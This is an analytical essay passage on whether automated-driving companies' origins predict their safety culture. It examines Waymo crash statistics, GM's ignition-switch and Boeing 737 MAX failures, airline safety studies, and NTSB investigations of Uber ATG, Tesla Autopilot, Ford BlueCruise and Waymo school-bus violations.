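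Waymo's record includes fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other cars. Shaban reported it as the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park and, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, giving way to a pedestrian. The rider fell into the next lane as another car was passing, and Understanding AI notes that he died in hospital. In August 2026, after the mileage cut-off, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and threw him against a Waymo (police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026).

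With two fatal crashes, the upper bound $\mu$ on the expected number solves

$$e^{-\mu}\left(1 + \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{2}\right) = 0.05$$

which gives $\mu \approx 6.3$, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. That is nearly twice the national death rate. The best single estimate, two crashes in 271.3 million miles, is 0.74 per 100 million. But average drivers with a rate of 1.25 would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time, so Waymo's lower figure could easily be chance.

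The estimate is also unstable. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, did the same calculation for Zipper when Waymo had driven 127 million miles and concluded that its rate was worse than the national average. The same two crashes spread over the mileage to June 2026 give a rate well below that average. Another fatal crash or two would change the comparison again. However, Waymo's percentages imply that it counts only three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most one of those can be a further fatal crash.

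Raifman's comparison is also somewhat unfair to Waymo. The national figure counts deaths, while Waymo's counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. When two human drivers collide and one dies, the national figure rises by one death, but two cars were in a fatal crash. The average car's rate of involvement in fatal crashes is therefore probably higher than the national figure of 1.25.

Neither crash seems to have been Waymo's fault. Counting only deaths that Waymo caused would return the total to zero and the upper bound to 1.1. But the human figure would then have to exclude deaths that no driver caused, which would lower it and could erase the narrow margin. Koopman thinks a clear answer needs about 2 billion miles. Waymo drove roughly 100 million in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would take more than eight years to reach 2 billion.

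The evidence on serious injuries is firmer. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Even if Waymo was lucky and its true expected number was 8.8 (the top of the 95 per cent range for a count of three), the reduction would still be about 85 per cent.

### From one company's record to a culture

Waymo's record can't be credited to software-first companies in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco and found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than a human benchmark, while Cruise crashed much more often. Cruise had software founders but belonged to a carmaker, so its record could count against either group. Even if it is counted against the carmakers, Uber ATG's record still counts against the software companies.

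There is hardly any evidence either way for the other entrants. IIHS could not calculate their crash rates because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage. Understanding AI found that Tesla removes the description of what happened from its federal crash reports. This selective disclosure probably makes the group look safer than it is, since a company with good figures has more reason to publish them.

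A developer can also have a good safety record despite weak safety practices. Uber ATG, for example, had an uneventful record on the Tempe route before the crash there. The NTSB is investigating Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses in Austin, but such incidents don't add to the injury count unless a car hits somebody.

Defenders of Waymo can reply that the purpose of a safety culture is to prevent harm, so a company that documents hazards thoroughly but injures more pedestrians is not safer. This reply is persuasive for injury crashes. Waymo has kept its injury crash rate low through many software versions and in several cities, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without some reliable way of finding faults and holding back bad releases.

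The reply is weaker for deaths, where the numbers are too small, and for a fault that might affect the whole fleet at once. It also cannot help anyone judge a version that has not yet driven on public roads. Waymo uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and uses crash data only afterwards, to check whether that process worked.

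## The case that origin predicts little

The arguments for carmakers and for software companies both assume that a company's habits outlast the conditions that formed them. Many writers on system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to whole organisations rather than single faulty parts, doubt this. They think how a company handles risk depends mainly on who runs it now, what it rewards, how many people it pays to check the work, and how hard regulators and courts press it. All of these can change within a few years.

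The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen found that defences against accidents tend to wear away when the pressure to save money dominates, as Dobbe recounts in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A manager who cuts an inspection saves money at once. Usually nothing goes wrong, because other safeguards remain, so the cut looks sensible and the next manager starts from a lower level of protection. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, adds that this drift is predictable, so an organisation can watch for it and stop it.

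Recovery can also be quick. USS Thresher sank with 129 people aboard in April 1963, and by December the US Navy had set up SUBSAFE, a programme that controls and documents the work on which a submarine's watertightness depends. The Navy has lost one nuclear submarine since, USS Scorpion in 1968. Kroll and colleagues report that the Navy had left safety-critical work out of Scorpion's overhaul to get the boat back to sea sooner. Nobody has established why Scorpion sank, so the example is suggestive at best.

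### The ignition switch at GM

GM had been making cars for more than ninety years when one of its engineers approved an ignition switch in 2002 that turned far more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a pothole could move the key of a moving Chevrolet Cobalt out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes and kept the airbags from deploying. GM did not recall the car until February 2014. By September 2015 it had acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the Department of Justice's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, while IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) put the confirmed total at 124.

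GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. In his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), Valukas said that the engineers who looked into the stalling in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that it disabled the airbags, and classed it as a matter of customer convenience. GM's staff understood that cost should not count once they had identified a safety problem. Since the engineers had not identified the stalling as one, they considered cost and turned down several fixes because there was "no acceptable business case".

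GM had a committee that should have caught the mistake. It brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car so that someone would notice when a fault in one system affected another. Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (2014) describes a March 2005 presentation to this committee that listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. GM had already told its dealers to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings.

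The ignition switch went through so many committees that Valukas struggled to identify anyone who had made a decision, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* quotes him as explaining that no single person was responsible once a committee was. In what employees called the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing about it. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show whose job it was.

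In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number, so for years GM's own investigators could not see why cars from 2008 onwards had such a different accident record with apparently the same switch. People outside GM had connected the airbag failures to the switch by 2007. GM's investigators did not understand the problem until 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took two switches apart and compared them, and the recall came ten months later.

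Much of this fits the view that present pressures matter most. Jennings and Trautman (2016), in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, quote Valukas's account of "extraordinary cost-cutting" in the 2000s, when GM reduced its engineering staff and gave the remaining engineers more work. Valukas found no evidence that anyone had knowingly traded safety for money, but could not rule out that the cuts had delayed a solution. Outside pressure was also weak. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) describes the regulator's missed opportunities to find the defect.

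Valukas was working for GM, and the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) accused him of leaving out evidence that top managers did regard stalling as a safety defect. If the accusation is correct, GM's failure had more to do with concealment than with ignorance. Either explanation weakens the case that decades of regulation make a carmaker cautious.

But GM's longer history is evidence against the idea that culture changes quickly. Jennings and Trautman find the same pattern of complaints, inaction and eventual exposure in the Corvair of the 1960s and in a series of fuel-tank fires over which GM was still in court decades later. In 1973 a GM engineer calculated that deaths in such fires cost the company $2.40 per car. Three scandals picked from about fifty years cannot establish that the culture stayed the same in between. If it did, GM's earlier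 conduct would have been a good predictor of its later failures.

Within months of the scandal, General Motors put a single vice-president in charge of safety and added 35 safety investigators. These changes to its structure don't show whether employees stopped nodding in agreement and then doing nothing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The link between commercial pressure and engineering is easier to follow at Boeing, because much of it involved one promise to customers. The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used the reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes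 killed 346 people.

Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that Boeing announced in July 2014 that these pilots would not need simulator training, two years before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided the matter. From then on, any new feature that pilots had to learn about could lead regulators to require that training. Boeing removed the references to MCAS from the training manual.

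INSAG, the nuclear advisory group, suggested asking whether an organisation's rewards depend on safety. In September 2016 Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to keep the training below simulator level. The chief technical pilot talked at least one airline out of simulator sessions and told a colleague that he saved the company "a sick amount" of money.

Boeing's technical checks also suffered. Its engineers changed the MCAS software in 2016 but did not reassess what would happen if parts of it failed. In one simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Managers had put up countdown clocks to remind staff of deadlines, and the chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor, according to Roll Call's *House committee* (2020).

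The FAA did little to counter the pressure. According to the House findings summarised in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. After the first crash, the agency estimated that an uncorrected fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

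Dobbe takes the case to show that a company's safety culture can fail even in an industry known for it. It is less clear how fast Boeing's culture decayed. Critics often date the decline to its merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, fourteen years before it launched the MAX. If they are right, the old habits took a decade or more to fade, and during that time Boeing's engineering tradition would still have been some evidence of its safety culture.

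### New and established airlines after deregulation

GM and Boeing attract attention because they failed, so neither case shows how a newcomer would have done in their place. American airlines allow a better comparison. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, and new airlines soon competed with companies that had been flying for decades. Old and new airlines flew similar aircraft under the same regulator, so product and regulation differed much less than they do in automated driving.

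In 1989, Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared the two groups' accidents, near-collisions in the air, maintenance spending and federal inspection results, and found no significant evidence that the new airlines were less safe. In a 1990 study, Nancy Rose tested whether the finances of 35 large airlines predicted their accidents between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, particularly if they were smaller. This favours the view that present pressures matter, although bad management might cause both the financial losses and the accidents.

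However, Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins, also writing in 1989, found that passengers on the new jet airlines had a clearly higher risk of death per flight than passengers on the established ones. In 1996, a crash in Florida killed 110 people on ValuJet, which had been flying for less than three years. Later that year, the US General Accounting Office reported that some new airlines had higher rates of accidents, incidents and enforcement actions in their early years. In 2005, Raghavan and Rhoades returned to Rose's question with data up to 2002 and again found a link between profits and safety, mostly among small regional airlines.

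The studies can disagree partly because fatal accidents are so rare. Suppose new airlines would be expected to have 2 accidents during a study if they were as safe as the old ones. Chance alone would produce 5 or more about 5.3 per cent of the time, so a researcher using the usual 5 per cent limit would need to see at least 6 before calling the newcomers more dangerous. If they were in fact twice as dangerous, with 4 expected accidents, they would reach 6 only about 21 per cent of the time, and the researcher would miss the doubled risk nearly four times in five. Kanafani and Keeler's use of inspections and maintenance spending helps because those data are much more plentiful, but they measure safety less directly.

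The airline evidence is also a poor match for the question about automated driving. The new airlines were inexperienced companies, but many of their pilots and mechanics came from older airlines, and none of the new companies brought the habits of the software industry. The evidence is more relevant to whether young companies are dangerous than to whether a company's original industry matters. If newcomers are riskier for a few years and then catch up, a company's time in its present field would matter more than what it did before.

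### Can a company carry its culture with it?

The sociologist Susan Silbey makes a more basic objection to inferring a company's safety culture from its past. Kroll and colleagues draw on a 2009 article in which Silbey criticises engineers for treating culture like an operating system that an organisation can install. Kroll and colleagues describe culture as a set of norms and meanings that grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. Culture affects which safety actions people see as possible and legitimate, but people still have to carry them out.

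Kroll and colleagues give the example of a junior pilot who overrules a senior one. A good culture makes this acceptable, but whether it works depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. The same pilot might keep quiet at an airline that punishes delays. Similarly, a carmaker could move its best safety engineers into an automated-driving unit and find that their objections no longer stop anything, because they have no authority over the unit's launch date.

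This is a good argument against assuming that habits transfer intact. It is also a problem for the claim that companies can rebuild a safety culture in a few years, since reformers cannot install one either. Kroll and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers assigned someone to argue against the group. This had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or the others saw it as a formality. New safety officers and committees, such as those companies announce after a scandal, could easily have the same limited effect. And if culture grows out of an organisation's history, as Silbey holds, then history still matters, and supporters of the imprinting theory would agree on that point.

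### Guarantees and odds

GM and Boeing show that a long engineering tradition does not guarantee safety, but it may still lower the odds of a serious failure. Suppose that within a decade 10 of 100 incumbents have a serious safety failure, as do 30 of 100 software-first entrants. The ten failures at famous manufacturers would lead to books and congressional hearings, yet the entrants would still be three times as likely to fail. Estimating the odds also requires counting the companies that did not fail, which don't get long investigative reports.

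Even a difference this large would be of limited use for comparing two individual companies. In 66 per cent of random pairings of one incumbent with one entrant, both companies have the same outcome, usually no failure. Only the entrant fails in 27 per cent, and only the incumbent in 7 per cent.

Direct evidence about how a company works could easily matter more. Suppose that managers punish people who report faults at 80 per cent of the companies that will fail and at 20 per cent of the others, whatever their origin. The share of companies that fail would then be:

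| Origin | Managers punish reports | Managers do not |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 8 of 26 (31%) | 2 of 74 (3%) |
| Software-first entrant | 24 of 38 (63%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |

An incumbent that punishes bad news is about three times as likely to fail as an entrant that does not, although origin alone would favor the incumbent. Origin still helps predict failure within each column because the evidence about how managers treat bad news is imperfect, but it adds less as that evidence improves.

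The numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much closer together. If origin predicts little, accident reports and recall filings should show that companies of the same origin differ from one another about as much as they differ from companies of the other origin. They should also show companies changing noticeably after a new chief executive, a financial crisis or a fatal crash.

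## What accident investigators found at Uber, Tesla, Ford and Waymo

Of the crashes discussed in this section, the NTSB attributed only Uber ATG's crash in Tempe to a company's safety culture. It is also the only one for which investigators described the company's management at length. For Tesla and Ford, they mostly examined the product and its driver, and their work on Waymo is unfinished. But all four companies relied at some point on a person to make up for what the software could not do, so we can compare how they handled that risk.

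### Uber: from detection to impact

Uber's car was travelling at about 44 mph at night when its radar detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car hit her 5.6 seconds later. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
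| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
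| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel |

Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere except at a crosswalk, although ATG's staff knew that people crossed elsewhere. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and ATG trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies.

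With 1.2 seconds left before impact, avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than ATG allowed. ATG limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of change to 5 m/s³. When more was needed, the software delayed braking for one second to confirm the hazard and give the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. If braking within the limits could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. ATG said it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no hazard.

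A rough calculation suggests that the jerk limit mattered as well as the lost second. At 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even without the delay, it would have been doing more than 30 mph when it hit her. The same maximum braking under the 20 m/s³ limit that ATG adopted afterwards could have slowed it to the low 20s.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but ATG disabled it whenever the ATG system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo agreed that the systems were incompatible. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that, with its emergency braking on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and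 the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. ATG had both systems working together within nine months of the crash, so the incompatibility was real but not very hard to fix.

### The decisions that left one safeguard

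With Volvo's braking off and its own braking restricted, ATG depended on the operator. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

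Until the autumn of 2017, ATG put two people in each car. It merged their jobs after fitting a tablet that made it easier to take notes on the software's behaviour, and it told investigators that using one operator let it run more cars. The NTSB objected that the second person had been an extra pair of eyes and a reminder to the first to pay attention. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

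ATG usually checked its recordings of operators only after someone reported a possible offence. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 operators breaking the phone ban and dismissed nine of them. Finding so many offenders with so little checking should have prompted ATG to check more often. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched the Tempe operator's recordings before the crash. ATG had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative but not safety.

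Each of these decisions had a technical or operational reason, and each removed a safeguard on the assumption that the others would hold. This closely resembles the gradual erosion that Rasmussen described. ATG had no safety division or full-time safety manager, so nobody was responsible for assessing the decisions' combined effect. People were also unlikely to notice the problem from ATG's crash record. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the ATG car.

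The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that ATG contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a failure to guard against their complacency, and it traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture".

### What Uber changed

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, with a top speed of 25 mph and two people in each car. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The new software accounted for jaywalkers and kept an object's history when it reclassified the object. It also braked without the one-second delay, even if braking could only soften the impact. In ATG's own simulation, this version would have recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before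 the original impact and stopped in time.

The company also created a safety department independent of the development teams and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, and it recommended that ATG finish building its safety management system.

The reforms support the view that a crash can change a company's practices within months. But Arizona had suspended ATG's tests and the NTSB was investigating, so the company had strong reasons to reform whatever its managers believed. Uber sold ATG to Aurora in January 2021, before ATG had finished its safety management system, and nobody can know whether the changes would have lasted once the scrutiny faded.

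The NTSB also blamed Arizona's weak oversight and asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which the agency would then evaluate. When the report came out, 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test automated vehicles in California. Many developers besides Uber therefore neglected voluntary safety reporting.

### Tesla and the steering wheel

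ATG at least employed its operators and could have watched them. Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, depends on private drivers. The NTSB investigated three early crashes in which those drivers had stopped paying attention:

- In Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Model S drove under a lorry that was crossing the highway, and its driver died.
- In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Model S hit a fire engine parked in its lane. Nobody was hurt.
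- In Mountain View, California, in March 2018, a Model X steered out of its lane and hit a barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who died, had probably been distracted by a game on his phone.

Autopilot checked for attention by measuring torque, the slight twist of a hand on the steering wheel, and issued a warning if it detected none for long enough. It detected torque for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes before the Williston crash, and for less than a minute out of nearly 14 before the one in Culver City. These figures do not establish that the drivers were looking away the rest of the time, because a driver can watch the road without touching the wheel. Torque can also register while a driver with a hand on the wheel reads a phone. The NTSB concluded from Williston that torque was a poor measure of a driver's attention.

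The Williston driver was also using Autopilot on a road with cross traffic. Tesla had not designed it for such roads, but the software did not prevent its use there. After a later crash, Tesla told the NTSB that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where the system is suitable. That is consistent with the definition of Level 2, but it leaves the decision to the driver, whose overconfidence the NTSB had identified as the problem.

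In all three crashes, the NTSB cited the driver's inattention and reliance on the automation, and a design that did too little to prevent either. It did not mention Tesla's safety culture in any of the three probable causes. Tesla also improved its driver monitoring with a September 2016 software release that shortened the time before a warning and locked out drivers who ignored repeated warnings. In 2021, it began using a camera inside some models to check whether the driver was paying attention.

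### Six companies, two recommendations

After Williston, the NTSB sent the same two recommendations to Tesla and five established carmakers (BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen and Volvo), all of which sold Level 2 cars in the United States. It asked them to stop drivers from using the automation in conditions it was not designed for (H-17-41). It also asked for a better way to sense whether the driver was engaged and to alert a driver who was not (H-17-42).

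This is the closest the NTSB's work comes to a controlled comparison. The companies sold the same kind of product under the same regulator and received the same advice at the same time. Compliance was voluntary, so their responses are some evidence of their habits.

By November 2019, most of the six companies had described their current and planned efforts to keep drivers engaged, including possible improvements to driver monitoring, according to the NTSB. The agency rated the overall response to H-17-42 as acceptable, although the recommendation was still open. But in February 2020, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that five companies had responded and that Tesla had ignored the recommendations. His successor, Jennifer Homendy, was still pressing Elon Musk to act in October 2021.

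The result favours the established carmakers, but it is weak evidence. If exactly one of the six companies was going to ignore the letter, regardless of origin, there was a one in six chance that it would be Tesla. A polite reply about future plans may also show only that a company is used to dealing with government agencies, which would be compliance, the first stage in the IAEA's scheme. Tesla had changed Autopilot's warnings without replying, although it did not do what either recommendation asked. Relations between Tesla and the investigators were poor in any case. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from the Mountain View investigation for publishing information about the crash, though Tesla said it had chosen to leave.

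Tesla's disputed classification adds to the difficulty. Its silence is evidence that origin matters if Tesla counts as software-first, but if Tesla counts as an incumbent, the silence shows that incumbents differ among themselves.

### Ford's camera and its gaps

Ford was not among the six companies, but its Level 2 system, BlueCruise, has versions of both features the NTSB had asked for. The hands-free mode works only on certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, and a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. Supporters of the carmakers would predict safeguards like these.

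Two crashes in early 2024 nevertheless killed three people in stationary vehicles, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. In Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Both drivers were using BlueCruise hands-free at night, and neither they nor their cars braked.

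The camera triggered an alert only after the driver had looked away continuously for more than five seconds. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car covers about 550 feet in that time. A brief glance at the road restarted the timer, so a driver who repeatedly looked at a screen for 4.8 seconds and at the road for 0.2 would spend 96 per cent of the time looking away and never receive an alert. The San Antonio driver, who was probably distracted by the navigation display, had repeatedly looked away from the road, with only very brief glances back. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. The system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight, so she could have used hers without triggering an alert.

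Ford also knew that the car might not respond to a stopped vehicle. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance, ignores any vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because it feared that the sensors would mistake signs or bridges for stopped vehicles and make the car brake suddenly in traffic. The separate emergency braking system has no such cut-off, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect any current system of this type to react reliably to a stationary vehicle at high speed at night. The owner's manual gave general warnings about cruise control but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

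Like ATG, Ford restricted automatic braking because of false alarms and relied on a person to deal with the real hazards the car would miss. ISO 26262 might even encourage this trade-off, because engineers who follow it often give unwanted braking a very strict safety level, while they can assume an attentive driver will brake when the car fails to.

Ford's driver settings created other weaknesses. Drivers could switch off emergency braking until the next time they started the car and still use BlueCruise. An optional system adjusted the cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers could set it to go up to 20 mph faster. In the Philadelphia work zone, where the limit was 45 mph, that would have allowed 65 mph, or 75 if the car was still using the road's normal limit of 55. The car did not record which limit the system had detected or whether the system was on. At 72.4 mph, the Ford carried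 about 2.6 times the kinetic energy it would have had at 45.

The restriction to mapped highways applies only to BlueCruise's hands-free mode. A second mode, for drivers who keep their hands on the wheel, works on any road with suitable lanes and markings at up to 113 mph. This mode checks the driver using both the camera and steering torque, and first warns about missing torque after 15 seconds.

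| | Tesla Autopilot (crashes in 2016–2018) | Ford BlueCruise (crashes in 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the driver | Torque on the steering wheel | Camera in both modes, plus torque when hands are required |
| Limits on where it works | Did not keep drivers to suitable roads | Mapped highways when hands-free; no limit on road type when hands are required |
| Main gap in the check | A hand on the wheel counts as attention | A brief glance resets the timer; a phone in the line of sight passes as the road |
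| NTSB's criticism of the design in its probable causes | Let drivers disengage or monitored them poorly | Could not detect the stopped vehicle (San Antonio); allowed excessive speed (Philadelphia) |

Ford's design was clearly stronger than Tesla's, but Ford began offering BlueCruise in 2021, after the NTSB had published its Tesla reports, and could learn from them. Timing cannot explain everything, because GM's Super Cruise already had both a driver camera and a restriction to mapped highways when it went on sale in 2017, between the Williston and Mountain View crashes. Super Cruise is the best evidence in the carmakers' favour, although GM had also taken more than a decade to recall its faulty ignition switch.

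The NTSB recommended that Ford make its camera system count repeated short distractions, recognise when a driver is looking at a phone and give quicker alerts. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and to tighten the speed setting. These recommendations cover new vehicles, so owners of existing cars may not benefit.

As supporters of fleet operators would expect, the NTSB also found delays in carmakers learning of crashes that involved partial automation. Ford's cars did not automatically transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off.

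### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has much better information about its cars, but it has had trouble stopping them from passing school buses. Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

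The school district in Austin then documented 19 violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The district could detect violations without a collision because its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Waymo may have found some of these incidents in its own data first, but the public evidence came largely from outsiders, which slightly weakens the argument that a fleet operator finds its own faults.

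The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving when buses pick up and drop off students. Tanya Topka of NHTSA emailed the company on 24 November 2025 to ask whether it would comply (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had told the agency that it finished installing a software fix on 17 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). In early December, Waymo announced a recall but declined to suspend service because it believed the fix was sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that cars stopping for a bus could start moving again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm.

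Another violation occurred on the morning of 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was loading students in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's car was the first to stop for it, so the software had responded better than several drivers before the assistant's error. Two days later, the district reported a further violation, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

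A change to the driving software might not prevent this kind of error, which may depend on what the assistant could see, how much time there was and what training Waymo had provided. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined the probable cause of the January incident or the other Austin violations.

In November 2026, NHTSA began a review of whether the recall had worked. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA found that most of the incidents in its earlier investigation happened after Waymo had installed the fix. The fix therefore did not remove the hazard, though it may still have reduced violations. About two-thirds of a school year falls after 17 November, so most violations could have occurred in that period even if their rate had stayed the same or fallen somewhat. Waymo replied that it had received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre (2026),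 in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

Waymo's refusal to stop driving during the school run is probably the most revealing part of the episode, because the company had to weigh service against safety before it knew whether the fix was good enough. Pausing for a few hours each school day would have lost it some business but given it time to check. Waymo has paused other services, including its freeway rides, so one refusal is not enough to show a general habit.

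### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl who was crossing the street mid-block near her school in Santa Monica. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press's *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The girl reported minor injuries. The NTSB found that the car pulled over on a remote assistant's instructions and stayed there until the police arrived.

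Waymo said that the girl came out from behind a tall parked vehicle and that its car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 before hitting her. Waymo also claimed, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If Waymo's account is right, its software handled an unexpected pedestrian far better than ATG's had. But the crash happened during drop-off time, with a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby, and a careful driver might have gone slower than 17 mph. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating the crash separately, and the NTSB has not determined the cause.

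### How far the cases can be compared

The NTSB's wording is not enough to conclude that ATG had a bad safety culture and Ford a good one. The Tempe report covers ATG's staffing, training, discipline and management. The Ford report covers the cars, the drivers, the roads and the federal rules on reporting crashes, but has no comparable section on Ford's management. Its summary and probable causes do not mention safety culture, and it gives little basis for judging Ford's. Investigators might have found equally revealing decisions at Ford if they had asked who chose the 20 mph setting and whether anyone objected.

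The companies could also fail in different ways. Tesla and Ford sold cars to private drivers, including one who drove after drinking, while ATG's operators were its own employees and Waymo's taxis have no driver. A company is responsible for supervising its own employees and can do so, but even a careful carmaker can't stop every customer from misusing a car. The comparison between Tesla and Ford avoids most of this problem, so it deserves more weight than one between Ford and Uber.

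The evidence is also limited by which events the NTSB chose to investigate, and none of these investigations concerns Level 2 cars from GM or Mercedes-Benz. Those companies' systems may be safer, or their drivers may have used them less or been luckier. Defects that a company had to report, whether or not the NTSB investigated, are better evidence of how it behaves when nobody has died.

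## What recall histories show

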